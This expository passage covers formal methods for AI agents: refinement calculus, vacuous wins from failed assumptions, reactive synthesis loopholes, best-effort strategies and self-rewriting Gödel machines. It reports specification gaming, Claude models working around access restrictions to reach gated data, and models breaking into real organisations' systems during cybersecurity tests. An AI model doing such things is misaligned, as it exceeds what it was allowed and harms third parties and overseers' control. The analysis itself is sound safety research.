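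In a model of an AI system's surroundings, assumptions are usually about the world, for example that a server is up, a road is clear or a sensor works. If an assumption fails, the game ends and the agent wins, but the people who wanted the job done bear the loss. The real system also keeps running, and the proof doesn't cover what it does next.

### Switching off the servers

A variant of the routing problem shows how an agent can exploit this. A power cut may now take both servers down, which we write as y = off, and the router has a maintenance switch that turns both servers off. The contract is

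(y := 0 ⊓ y := 1 ⊓ y := off) ; (skip ⊔ y := off) ; [y ≠ off] ; (x := 0 ⊔ x := 1)

The designer has a good reason to include the assumption [y ≠ off], since no router can deliver a request during a power cut. But every state with y = off counts as a win just before the assumption, whatever the goal is. The router can reach such a state from any state by using its switch before the assumption applies, so wp contains every state for every goal.

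For the goal x = y, the mistake is easy to overlook because the router can also achieve the goal as intended, by leaving the switch alone and matching y. But suppose server 0 is cheaper to run, and the designer asks for every request to reach server 0, making the goal x = y = 0. This is impossible when only server 1 is up. In the calculation, the router can still always enforce the goal, by switching everything off.

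### Testing with an impossible goal

A designer can check for this fault by calculating wp(S, false). No final state satisfies the goal false, so the agent can enforce it only by a vacuous win. Because wp is monotonic, every state in wp(S, false) is also in wp(S, q) for every goal q. In the routing contract with the switch, wp(S, false) contains every state.

Back and von Wright's contract with the assertion {x > 1} also has a version with an assumption:

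x := 1 ; (x := x + y ; [x > 1] ⊔ x := x + z) ; y := x − 1

When y ≤ 0, taking the first alternative in the version with an assertion breaks the assertion and loses. In S, which has an assumption instead, the same choice makes the assumption fail and wins for every goal, including x = 1,000, so wp(S, false) is the set of states where y ≤ 0.

The set wp(S, false) contains the states from which a vacuous win is available, but someone still has to decide whether such a win is acceptable. In nim, for example, leaving the opponent stuck is the intended way to win.

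An empty result doesn't rule out vacuous wins either. Suppose the switch can turn off only server 1:

(y := 0 ⊓ y := 1 ⊓ y := off) ; (skip ⊔ {y = 1} ; y := off) ; [y ≠ off] ; (x := 0 ⊔ x := 1)

If the environment brings up server 0, the router cannot make the assumption fail, so wp(S, false) is empty. But the router can still "enforce" x = y = 0 from every state. When server 0 comes up, it sends the request there, and when server 1 comes up, it switches that server off. The second win is vacuous, and the test at the start of the contract does not detect it.

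The remedy is to repeat the test at each of the agent's turns, using the part of the contract that remains. When the router may use the switch, the test picks out y = 1 and y = off. Of these, y = 1 is the loophole, and y = off is a power cut, for which the router isn't responsible.

### Winning by never finishing

Some logics, such as that of Mamouras, add a fourth route by counting an endless run as a win. Their proofs guarantee only *partial correctness*, which means that the goal holds *if* the program ends. Under partial correctness, the loop

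while x ≠ y do skip od

reaches x = y from every starting state, because it can stop only when x = y. If x is 0 and y is 1, the loop does nothing forever and the request never leaves the router.

*Total correctness*, used by Dijkstra and by Back and von Wright, also requires the program to end. The same endless loop is as bad as abort under total correctness and as good as magic under partial correctness. A designer who uses a partial-correctness logic can again test by setting the goal to false, which also finds the states from which the agent can win by never stopping.

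Partial correctness can show that nothing bad happens while a controller runs forever, but it can't show that the controller does anything useful. For example, a router that never sends any requests meets the requirement never to send one to the wrong server. Designers therefore also require that certain things keep happening, such as every request eventually getting an answer. These requirements usually depend on assumptions about what the environment will keep doing.

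### The same loophole in automatic controller design

*Reactive synthesis* automatically constructs controllers that respond to their environment indefinitely. The designer specifies assumptions about the environment and the guarantees the system must meet, and the usual method is to find a system that satisfies "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win, or by injuring one of them in the last few minutes.

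One example is a system that must grant each request at the next step. The environment is assumed to make infinitely many requests, but never to repeat a request before receiving a grant. If the system grants nothing, the environment must break one of these assumptions, either by repeating its request too early or by never making another. The system then satisfies its specification without granting any requests.

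Many tools use a restricted type of specification called GR(1), for which synthesis is faster. GR(1) blocks this trick because the system must keep its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its step-by-step assumptions, and in the trick the system breaks its guarantee first. But if the designer changes "grant at the next step" to "grant eventually", the trick works again, because there is no step at which the system has already broken its guarantee.

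Assumptions can also fail without the system causing the failure. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that has to work when fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the assumption is false, and a controller that stopped serving planes altogether would still meet the specification.

Real tools produce controllers like these. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, used the synthesis tool slugs to control a robot in a maze of six cells. The robot had to keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that a second robot would keep visiting the other two. Both had to pass through the same two cells in the middle. In the strategy that slugs produced, the first robot waits until the second has moved up, then stays forever in one of the second robot's target corners. The second robot can't complete its rounds,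 so the assumption fails and the first robot no longer has to complete its own.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, call a specification *non-well-separated* if it lets the system win by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. They examined 79 specifications and found that this loophole was common. Their method also finds a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the problem.

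The standard check is a version of the wp(S, false) test. In *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, Ehlers and Raman (2014) add an impossible guarantee to the specification and recalculate the winning positions. From any position that is still winning, the system can win only if an assumption is broken. In their example, two robots share a workspace. The designer assumes that when the robots are next to each other and the first stays still, the second will eventually move. The check finds positions where the first robot can trap the second against a wall. Ehlers and Raman fixed this by counting the assumption as satisfied whenever the robot is in the top row, and the first robot could still do its job.

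*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of check to software for real and simulated robots. It distinguishes vacuous wins that are available whatever the environment does at the start from those that become available only later. The two maintenance switches above differ in this way.

One of their simulated robots had to deliver an item. The designers assumed that a failed movement would eventually succeed, and used a flag to record that a movement was outstanding. But nothing made the robot try again. The synthesised strategy could enter a cycle of three states in which the robot kept trying to put the item down and never tried to move. A movement that the robot doesn't attempt can't succeed, so the assumption stayed false forever and the strategy counted as winning.

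Conner and colleagues therefore also check the finished controller for cycles from which it can't reach the goal, and refuse to run a controller that has one. A controller that passes may still never reach the goal, because it can go round a cycle forever even if the cycle has an exit.

### Repairs and what they cost

A designer can close the loophole in the routing contract in several ways. The table assumes the original switch, which turns off both servers.

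| Version of the contract | Can the router enforce x = y? | If a server is up when the router's turn comes, can the router still win vacuously? |
|---|---|---|
| assumption [y ≠ off] after the switch | yes | yes |
| assertion {y ≠ off} after the switch | no | no |
| assumption [y ≠ off] before the switch | yes | no |
| assumption [y ≠ off], but no switch | yes | no |

Turning the assumption into an assertion makes the router responsible for keeping a server up. It can no longer gain by switching the servers off, but it also loses whenever there is a power cut, so the designer can't prove that it ever succeeds. Conner and colleagues avoid this strict requirement by dropping the assumption that failed actions eventually succeed and weakening the guarantee instead. Their controller must keep reaching its goal unless actions fail infinitely often, so a robot whose gripper keeps failing meets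 its specification even if it never reaches its goal.

Placing the assumption before the router's move excuses the router only for power cuts that have happened by then. If a server can also fail between the check and the delivery, the router can lose because of a failure it did not cause. In a game with many rounds, the assumption in the second round comes after the agent's first move, so the agent can again win by making the assumption fail. The designer can add an assertion after each of the agent's moves, so that the agent loses if the move does immediate damage. This does not catch delayed damage, for example if the router overloads a server that crashes a round later.

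The third repair is to require that the agent cannot make the assumption false. Removing the switch does this, but the router may need the switch for maintenance. More generally, a designer can check that the environment can keep the assumption true whatever the agent does, by swapping the two players' roles and recalculating. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition "rather strong", because it excludes assumptions that depend even slightly on the agent's cooperation. When a specification can't be met without further assumptions, *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives a method for calculating new ones that restrict only the environment and are as weak as possible. However, finding the smallest set of fairness assumptions is computationally hard.

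A designer can also leave the agent's powers unchanged and restrict its strategy. Majumdar and colleagues require a strategy that always leaves the environment some way to meet the assumptions about what keeps happening. In the maze, their algorithm finds a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to pass and both complete their rounds. The worst-case running time grows at the same rate as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis. Adding a condition to the goal can't achieve the same effect, because a single run doesn't show what the environment *could* have done. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) also constructs controllers that never block an assumption, even when they could.

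Restricting the strategy in this way doesn't determine what the agent should do once an assumption has failed for other reasons. For that case, *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) ranks a system that meets its guarantees whether or not the assumptions hold above one that meets them only if the assumptions hold. A flight controller built this way would, if it could, keep serving planes even after more had arrived than the assumptions allow.

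### Faults that no calculation reveals

All these tests take the goal and the list of moves as given. If either is wrong, the agent can win by the rules of the contract and still do something nobody wanted.

AI researchers use the term *specification gaming* for behaviour that satisfies a stated goal but not the purpose behind it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which its Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. If the goal is only that the agent ends up with the data, these runs end in a goal state, so checking wp(S, false) does not detect them. The designer could forbid the workaround with an assertion, or add a variable that records whether the agent paid, but would first have to anticipate the workaround.

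The contract may also leave out moves that the real agent or its environment can make. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models were supposed to have no internet access. A configuration error left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case.

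A contract based on the description of those tests would have contained no move that reached an outside machine. Under that contract, a proof that the agent could never affect one would have been valid, even though the agent could do so in the real test. Somebody has to examine the real system to find a gap like this. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

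## Choosing when no strategy guarantees success

Even when the goal and the list of moves are right, the agent may have no winning strategy. The router is in this position when it has to choose before the servers settle. Suppose it can also decline to send the request, which we write as x := none:

(x := 0 ⊔ x := 1 ⊔ x := none) ; (y := 0 ⊓ y := 1)

The goal is still x = y. If the router picks one server, the environment may bring up the other, and if the router sends the request nowhere, it can't arrive. The weakest precondition for x = y is therefore empty after each of the three choices.

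But one of the servers will be up, so anyone who wants the request delivered would rather send it somewhere than nowhere. The weakest precondition can't express this preference, because it only separates choices that always succeed from the rest. The refinement order can't express it either, because each choice enforces a goal that the other two don't, such as x = none, so none refines another.

### Playing on from a lost position

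The program that Back and von Wright extracted for nim wins unless it faces a number of matches with remainder 1 on division by 3, in which case it gives up. Back and von Wright consider this reasonable against a perfect opponent but not very useful in practice, because a real opponent may make a mistake. They therefore let the program make any legal move from those positions. With I for the invariant, Q for the legal moves and Q′ for the winning ones, the program becomes

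if I then [Q′] else [Q]

With 4 matches left, the program can take one, and the opponent should then take two of the remaining 3. If the opponent takes only one, the program faces 2 matches and can win. The program can also take two at the start, and the opponent then loses at once if it takes both remaining matches. The program's only hopeless position is 1 match left, because it has to take that match.

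Back and von Wright present this as combining refinement with heuristics. Refinement permits the change because every statement refines abort. That is weak support for it, because replacing abort with an illegal move, such as taking four matches at once, would also be a refinement. Back and von Wright rate the new strategy only "equally good", since both programs are sure to win from the same positions.

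A player with no guaranteed win keeps playing in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. This reason is heuristic and can't be derived from the calculus, because a demonic opponent never makes a mistake. Back and von Wright's suggestion that the program might choose randomly between one match and two, to make its strategy harder to work out, is heuristic for the same reason.

### Comparing strategies by the environments they beat

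*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) applies a finer comparison from game theory to the automatic construction of strategies. An environment here is a complete rule for responding to whatever the agent does. One strategy *dominates* another if it reaches the goal in every environment where the other does. It *strictly dominates* the other if it also succeeds in at least one environment where the other fails. A strategy is *best-effort*, or *admissible*, if no strategy strictly dominates it.

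In the routing problem, the environment's response to "nowhere" makes no difference, which leaves four rules to consider.

| Server that the environment brings up | Router picks 0 | Router picks 1 | Router sends nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| always server 0 | success | failure | failure |
| always server 1 | failure | success | failure |
| the one the router picked | success | success | failure |
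| the one the router didn't pick | failure | failure | failure |

Picking either server strictly dominates sending nowhere. Neither choice dominates the other, because each succeeds in a row where the other fails, so both are best-effort. Aminof and colleagues note that such strategies can't be ranked without knowing which environments matter more. An assumption can sometimes decide between them. If the designer knows that server 1 is down for repairs, only the first row remains, and picking server 0 wins.

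Dominance also gives a reason to keep playing in nim. Starting from 4 matches, the program that gives up beats no opponent, while the improved program beats any opponent who answers its first move wrongly.

### Finding a best-effort strategy

A best-effort strategy always exists, even when no winning strategy does. A winning strategy dominates every other strategy, so whenever the agent can win, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. A designer can therefore ask for a best-effort strategy without giving up any available guarantee of success.

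Aminof and colleagues find such a strategy by solving two games on the same set of states, one in which the environment is an opponent and one in which it cooperates. From each state, the agent makes a winning move from the first game if it has one. Otherwise it makes a move from the second game that can still lead to the goal with the environment's help. If it can't reach the goal even with that help, the agent can make any move. For nim, this method gives Back and von Wright's improved program, because every legal move from 4, 7 or 10 matches leaves the opponent a chance to make a mistake.

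For goals in temporal logic, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, as is finding a winning strategy, which is why the paper is subtitled *Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up*. An earlier approach had suggested a quadruply exponential time bound.

Experiments in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) also suggest that computing best-effort strategies adds only a small overhead compared with computing strong plans, which work however the environment reacts. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, present a faster planner for problems where the agent sees the whole state. In their planning language, actions and goals can require facts to be true but never to be false. So if the agent can win from some state, it can also win from any state where the same facts and more are true. The planner stores only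 the smallest winning sets of facts, each of which can represent a huge number of states.

In tests on 47 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each, FONDANT answered 46 and the older tool BeSyftP answered 34. Of the 46 problems FONDANT answered, the agent could force the goal in 36, could reach it only with the environment's help in 8, and could not reach it at all in 2. On the problems that both tools answered, FONDANT took 0.3 seconds on average and BeSyftP took 75 seconds.

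*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* applies dominance to teams by using strategy profiles, which contain one strategy for each agent.

### Leaving out environments that break the rules

Choosing by dominance can lead to a bad strategy if the comparison includes environments that violate the designer's assumptions. Aminof and colleagues illustrate this with the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO, whose captors make it load cargo at a space port. C-3PO wants to stay in one piece until a rescuer arrives. The port's rule is to dismantle any droid that stops loading while boxes are waiting or hasn't finished when the ship has to leave.

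Among ports that follow these rules, idling at the start is certain to fail, so every best-effort strategy starts by loading. But suppose the goal is the implication "if the port follows its rules, C-3PO survives". One imaginable port breaks its rules by sparing the droid if it idles. If the droid loads, the ship leaves early and the port dismantles the droid, as the rules allow. Against that port, idling satisfies the implication and loading doesn't, so loading no longer dominates idling. A strategy can then be best-effort for the implication and still get C-3PO dismantled at every port that follows the rules.

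An assumption in a contract works like the implication, since the agent wins if the assumption fails. A designer comparing strategies should therefore count only the environments that satisfy the contract's assumptions.

### Succeeding wherever success was possible

Some researchers require a *dominant* strategy, which is stronger than a best-effort one because it dominates every alternative. According to *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), dominant strategies, unlike best-effort ones, do not always exist. The router has none when it moves first, because neither choice of server dominates the other.

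In *Good-Enough Synthesis*, Almagor and Kupferman (2020) compare the agent with someone who knew in advance everything the environment would do. They call a sequence of environment moves *hopeful* if some sequence of agent moves would have reached the goal. A *good-enough* strategy succeeds on every hopeful sequence. In the routing problem, both y = 0 and y = 1 are hopeful, since the matching choice of x would have succeeded. A good-enough strategy would have to succeed in both cases, so the router again has none.

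Good-enough strategies can exist where winning ones don't. One of Almagor and Kupferman's examples translates into a routing problem with infinitely many rounds. In each round the router has to choose a server before it is settled which one is up, and its goal is to succeed infinitely often at each server. It can't guarantee this, because server 1 might never come up, but picking the server that was down in the previous round is a good-enough strategy. If both servers come up infinitely often, the active server keeps changing in both directions, and the router succeeds at every change.

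However, this router sends its request to the wrong server in every round without a change. If rounds last a second and the servers change once a month, almost every request fails, even though the strategy achieves the stated goal whenever that is possible. A router that picked the server that was up in the previous round would also reach the goal here, and it would deliver almost every request. But its strategy isn't good-enough, because it would keep failing if the servers swapped in every round, when always picking the server that had just been down would reach the goal.

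### Several goals and degrees of success

Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, criticise the all-or-nothing approach of ordinary synthesis, which returns no strategy if the agent can't guarantee every goal at once. They give each goal a weight and look for a strategy that secures as much total weight as possible. In one example, a robot has five equally valuable rooms to visit. One path is sure to lead to room 1. On the other, the environment decides whether the robot can visit rooms 2 and 3 or rooms 4 and 5.

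If the robot has to guarantee particular rooms in advance, it should take the first path, because the second guarantees no particular room. If only the number of rooms matters, it should take the second path, which always leads to two. Cao and colleagues also describe strategies that raise their target during a run. If the robot has reached room 2 and finds that it can now be sure of reaching both rooms 4 and 5, it should go to them, for a total of three, instead of going to room 3.

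The refinement calculus can handle this kind of problem even though its goals are yes-or-no. The designer records the visited rooms in the state and calculates the weakest precondition for "at least five rooms", then "at least four", and so on, until the precondition contains the starting state. Cao and colleagues' basic method for counting rooms works the same way, with one game for each possible total.

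They tested their methods on 1,145 sets of goals that no strategy could guarantee in full. Within five minutes per set, the methods solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of them. On 16 sets, the strategy that maximised the total achieved in each run guaranteed a higher total than any fixed list of goals. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) combines degrees of success with best effort, so that the agent can reach more demanding goals when the environment cooperates.

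Worst-case performance can also be a poor measure of a strategy when some environments are much harder than others. Almagor and Kupferman discuss a cleaning robot in a building where the environment controls the doors. If every door might stay shut, the robot can't guarantee that it will clean any room. They suggest dividing the number of rooms it cleans by the number of rooms with open doors. A robot that cleans both of two open rooms then scores better than one that cleans three of ten.

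### When one outcome is more likely

Suppose records show that server 0 is up 90% of the time, whatever the router does. Picking server 0 then succeeds with probability 0.9, picking server 1 succeeds with probability 0.1, and sending nowhere never succeeds. Server 0 is clearly the sensible choice, but the weakest precondition is empty for all three choices, and dominance rules out only sending nowhere. Adding the assumption [y = 0] to the contract would make server 0 a winning choice, but only because the contract would no longer count the tenth of requests that fail against the router.

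A calculation with numbers in place of truth values does find the right choice. It gives each state the highest average result that the agent can secure from there. A final state is worth 1 if it satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't, or any other number that measures how good it is. The calculation then works backwards, taking the largest value among the options when the agent chooses, the smallest when the choice is demonic, and the average weighted by probability when the event is random. Picking server 0 is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the largest of the three values. But the designer has to supply a probability for every random event and measure all outcomes on one scale, and the answer can depend heavily on that scale. If a request to the wrong server leaks a customer's data and the designer values this at −10, picking server 0 is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1. Sending nowhere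 is still worth 0, so it is now the best choice.

Almagor and Kupferman construct strategies of this kind for environments with known probabilities. A designer can average a strategy's performance over everything the environment might do, adjusting for how hard each case is, or over the hopeful cases alone. Constructing the strategy still takes doubly exponential time in both versions.

### What worst-case reasoning is good for

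Worst-case reasoning needs no probabilities, so a wrong estimate can't undermine it. If the router has a winning strategy, that strategy works whether server 0 is up 90% of the time or 10%, even if the rate changes.

This matters most when somebody wants the agent to fail. An attacker who notices that the router always picks server 0 can take that server down, and the success rate falls from 90% to zero. The router could partly protect itself by tossing a coin to choose a server. If the attacker has to act before seeing the result, and can't take down both servers, the router succeeds half the time whatever the attacker does. The coin doesn't help if the attacker sees the result first.

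Many environments behave without regard to the agent's goal, though, and a cautious model may include behaviour that never occurs in reality. Aminof and colleagues give both as reasons for wanting best-effort strategies. In such environments, a designer who considers only guarantees treats a strategy that fails once in a million runs as no better than one that always fails.

For a single yes-or-no goal, a designer can use all three methods without conflict. A winning strategy succeeds with probability 1 under any estimate, so no other strategy can rank above it. If there is no winning strategy, the one with the highest probability of success is also best-effort, as long as the environment has finitely many possible rules and each has a nonzero probability. Any strategy that strictly dominated it would have a higher probability of success.

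The methods can conflict when success comes in degrees. Suppose one path is certain to take a robot to exactly one room, and another takes it to five rooms with probability 0.9 and to none otherwise. The first path has the better worst case (one room against none), but the second has the better average (4.5 rooms against one). A designer who can send the robot out every day may well prefer the second path, while one who has a single attempt and needs the robot to visit at least one room has good reason to choose the first.

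## Judging whether a changed agent is an improvement

Dominance and expected success compare strategies under one fixed contract. A developer who updates an agent often changes the contract too, by giving the agent a new tool, removing a permission or replacing a component. Refinement compares the old contract with the new one.

### Every goal, from every starting state

Changing an agent from S to T is a refinement, written S ⊑ T, only if from each starting state the agent can enforce under T every goal it could enforce under S.

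The assignments x := x + 1 and x := x + 2 show how strict refinement is as a test of improvement. For the goal x ≥ 10, adding 2 works from every state where adding 1 works, and also from 8. But from 0, adding 1 ensures x = 1 and adding 2 doesn't, so x := x + 2 does not refine x := x + 1. Nor does x := x + 1 refine x := x + 2, because only adding 2 ensures x = 2 from 0.

Back and von Wright prove that refinement is the weakest relation that preserves correctness. Any looser test would sometimes accept a replacement that breaks a guarantee of the original.

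The definition leaves little room to change finished programs. Suppose two programs contain no open choices and always end. If the old one turns state A into state B, it guarantees the goal "the final state is B", so the new one must also turn A into B to refine it. New behaviour is possible only from states where the old program guaranteed nothing, and later refinements must keep the first change made there. For example, if a program crashes on negative numbers, an update that returns 0 for them is a refinement. A later update that returns an error code of −1 is not, because it breaks the guarantee of 0.

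A developer can avoid this by comparing each update with a specification instead of the previous version. Back and von Wright write a specification as a contract in which the agent must meet the precondition and the environment then picks any state that satisfies the goal. They prove that a program meets the specification exactly when it refines this contract. If the specification covers only numbers from 0 up, both updates can satisfy it. But an update may then remove a useful guarantee that the specification omits.

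Loose descriptions also help with comparisons of speed. Bohrer and Platzer suggest that refinement could show whether one controller always reaches its goal faster than another. Suppose the state includes a clock t that starts at 0. A controller that always finishes at t = 5 doesn't refine one that always finishes at t = 10, because it no longer guarantees t = 10. But if the descriptions promise only an upper limit, the faster one is a refinement:

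[t := t′ | 0 ≤ t′ ≤ 10] ⊑ [t := t′ | 0 ≤ t′ ≤ 5]

### Replacing one part of a larger contract

Giving the agent more options or the environment fewer refines a game. Back and von Wright add two agent moves to their inc and dec game, and delete two environment moves, so that the agent can also enforce "x is −1 or 1" from x = 0. A refinement can also create vacuous wins. If it deletes the environment's only move at some point, the environment gets stuck there and the agent wins.

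The table lists when a change to a single instruction is a refinement.

| Change | It is a refinement if |
|---|---|
| {Q} to {Q′}, where the agent chooses | Q′ allows every move that Q allows |
| [Q] to [Q′], where the environment chooses | Q′ allows only moves that Q allows |
| [Q] to {Q}, where the choice passes to the agent | Q always allows at least one move |
| {g} to {h}, where our side must meet the condition | h is true whenever g is true |
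| [g] to [h], where the other side must meet the condition | g is true whenever h is true |

A refinement of one part is also a refinement of the whole. If S ⊑ T, then for any contracts A and B,

A ; S ; B ⊑ A ; T ; B

To see why, take any final goal q. The agent can enforce q under A ; S ; B from the states in wp(A, wp(S, wp(B, q))). Because T refines S, wp(T, wp(B, q)) contains all of wp(S, wp(B, q)). Replacing S with T therefore gives A a larger set of acceptable end states, and by monotonicity the agent can still enforce q from every state where it could before.

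The law also covers a part that is one option in a choice or one branch of an "if" instruction, but not the test in an "if". For example, changing the test from x ≥ 0 to x ≥ −5 sends some states to a different branch, which may be better or worse.

This law is why refinement must hold for every goal. The instructions that follow a part turn the final goal into an intermediate goal for that part, and the person replacing the part may not know the intermediate goal. For example, x := 3 and x := 4 both achieve x > 0. But if the next instruction is the assertion {x is odd}, replacing 3 with 4 makes the agent lose.

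The law is useful for accepting changes by proof because it makes the checking local. Suppose a developer has proved that a service with 1,000 components finishes every job without losing a request. To replace one component, the developer only has to prove that the new component refines the old one, and the proof about the whole service still holds. Refinement is also transitive (if T refines S and U refines T, then U refines S), so a self-rewriting program keeps its guarantees through any number of such changes.

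In Bohrer and Platzer's constructive logic, a proof of refinement also provides a method for converting a winning strategy for the old game into one for the new game with the same goal.

### When an extra option makes an agent worse

These guarantees are about what the agent *can* enforce, which may be more than it does. Take the router that moves second and sees y, and let it decline to send the request:

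(y := 0 ⊓ y := 1) ; (x := 0 ⊔ x := 1 ⊔ x := none)

This contract refines the one without the new option. An ideal router can ignore the new option and still match y every time, and it can now also enforce x = none. But if the actual router picks uniformly at random, the new option lowers its probability of matching y from 1/2 to 1/3.

| Router's options | Can an ideal router enforce x = y? | Success rate of a random router |
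|---|---|---|
| the server that is up | yes | 1 |
| server 0 or server 1 | yes | 1/2 |
| server 0, server 1 or nowhere | yes | 1/3 |

Each row of the table refines the row above it, and in each the random router does worse.

Real agents can have the same problem without choosing at random. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that whether more tools help a coding agent built on a language model depends on the model's training and the task. For example, a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. In a contract, however, the tool is one more angelic option, so it can only help.

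The reason is that angelic choice, as *Implementing angelic nondeterminism* explains, assumes an agent that resolves its choices intelligently. An actual component falls somewhere between the best and worst ways of choosing. If Q contains the legal moves and the component f always makes one of them, then

[Q] ⊑ f ⊑ {Q}

The relation on the left is true because a guarantee that holds for the worst legal move also holds for whatever move f makes. The relation on the right is true because an ideal chooser could always make the same move as f. Replacing an ideal chooser with an actual component therefore moves the contract down the order or leaves it where it is. A guarantee proved for {Q} may fail for f, but one proved for [Q] still holds, which is why it is useful to narrow Q to winning moves.

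An update can therefore be a proven refinement and still make the agent worse. Suppose the old agent chooses from Q with component f, and the new agent chooses from a larger set Q′ with component f′. The proof that {Q} ⊑ {Q′} shows that an ideal chooser does at least as well with Q′, but not that f′ chooses as well from Q′ as f did from Q. A developer who doesn't trust the component can treat its choice as demonic. Adding "nowhere" to the list then moves the contract down the refinement order instead of up, because the worst legal choice can leave the request unsent.

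### An ordering of power

Refinement covers every goal, including harmful ones. Suppose the router gains a switch that turns off both servers:

(y := 0 ⊓ y := 1) ; (x := 0 ⊔ x := 1 ⊔ y := off)

This refines the original contract, although every goal the router gains includes an outage among its acceptable outcomes. The refinement order ranks agents by what they could bring about, whether or not anyone would want it.

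Some contracts let the agent win vacuously, without reaching its goal. Among the rest, the highest in the refinement order is the one Back and von Wright call *choose*, which lets the agent change the state to any state at all. It is the highest because the agent can use it to enforce every goal that contains at least one state.

Because of vacuous wins, an agent can rise further in the refinement order by assuming more. Replacing the assumption [y ≠ off] with [y = 0] is a refinement, but the router then wins vacuously whenever server 0 is down, even if server 1 is working. Refinement can add vacuous wins but can't remove them. If the agent can enforce the impossible goal false under S, it can also enforce it under every refinement of S. Changing the assumption [y ≠ off] to the assertion {y ≠ off} therefore moves the agent down the refinement order. Anyone who uses refinement to decide which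 changes to accept should also repeat the test with the goal false after each change.

Changing sides reverses the order. If S° is the dual of S, in which the two sides swap roles, then

S ⊑ T exactly when T° ⊑ S°

This follows because the environment can enforce a goal exactly when the agent cannot enforce the opposite goal. So whenever the agent becomes able to enforce a goal, the environment is no longer able to prevent it.

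The environment can include the people an agent works for, so a gain for the agent can mean a loss of control for them. Suppose a human operator decides which server runs. Before the router had the switch, the operator could guarantee that one server would stay up. Now the operator can't, because the router moves last and may turn everything off. The router may never do so, but the operator has to rely on it not to.

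No change can let both the agent and the environment enforce more. If T refines S for both, then S and T refine each other, so they are equivalent. Refinement counts every goal, including those that nobody cares about, so people who care about only some goals can still agree that a change is good. For example, a better sensor may benefit both an operator and a router that share the goal of delivering requests.

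Removing options to make an agent safer is usually not a refinement from the agent's side. If the operator takes away the switch, the router can no longer enforce "both servers are off", so the contract moves down in the refinement order. A developer who accepted only refinements of the agent's contract could give the router the switch but never remove it. Judging changes from the operator's side would permit the removal, but it would also permit an update that stopped the router from ever choosing server 1, which would make it fail whenever server 0 was down.

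A more selective test lists some goals that the agent must remain able to enforce and some that it must not become able to enforce. This test can accept the removal of the switch and reject the loss of server 1. But somebody has to think of the harmful goals, and the developer can no longer use the simple law for replacing parts. Before testing one component, the developer must work out what each listed goal requires of it, given the rest of the contract.

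### Accepting changes by expected utility

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-rewriting program that also accepts changes by proof but judges them by a single measure. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its code, what is known about its environment, and a *utility function*, which assigns a number to how well things are going. A typical utility function is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

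The search program looks for a rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code unchanged. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the search program.

If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching, so the proof must also show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal relative to the utility function and the axioms, provided the axioms are consistent. A relaxed version of the machine also accepts rewrites that it can prove are no worse than keeping the current code.

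The difference from refinement is easy to see with the router. Suppose utility is the probability of delivering the request.

| Change | Is the new contract a refinement? | Does expected utility rise? |
|---|---|---|
| a router that can't see y picks server 0, which is up 90% of the time, instead of server 1 | no | yes, from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| a router that picks at random gains the option "nowhere" | yes, with its choice treated as angelic | no, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 |
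| a router that always matches y gains a switch that it never uses | yes, with its choice treated as angelic | no, it stays at 1 |

Schmidhuber's test gives the sensible answer for the random router because the proof is about the code that will run. It can also accept a change that gives up a useless ability. But the designer has to supply assumptions about the environment's probabilities and express everything that matters in one number. The test doesn't protect anything that number leaves out. For example, if the utility function gives no credit for a safety check, the machine may remove the check to save time. Refinement would forbid this if the check supported any guarantee about the final state.

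A proof doesn't always require calculating the utilities. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof search and takes almost no time to carry out. Such a rewrite may be easy to prove worthwhile. But the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove worthwhile, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory.

### Accepting changes by testing

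Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, so their Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead. It starts with one coding agent that has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an earlier agent, which studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code without changing the underlying language model. The system then tests the resulting agent on programming tasks.

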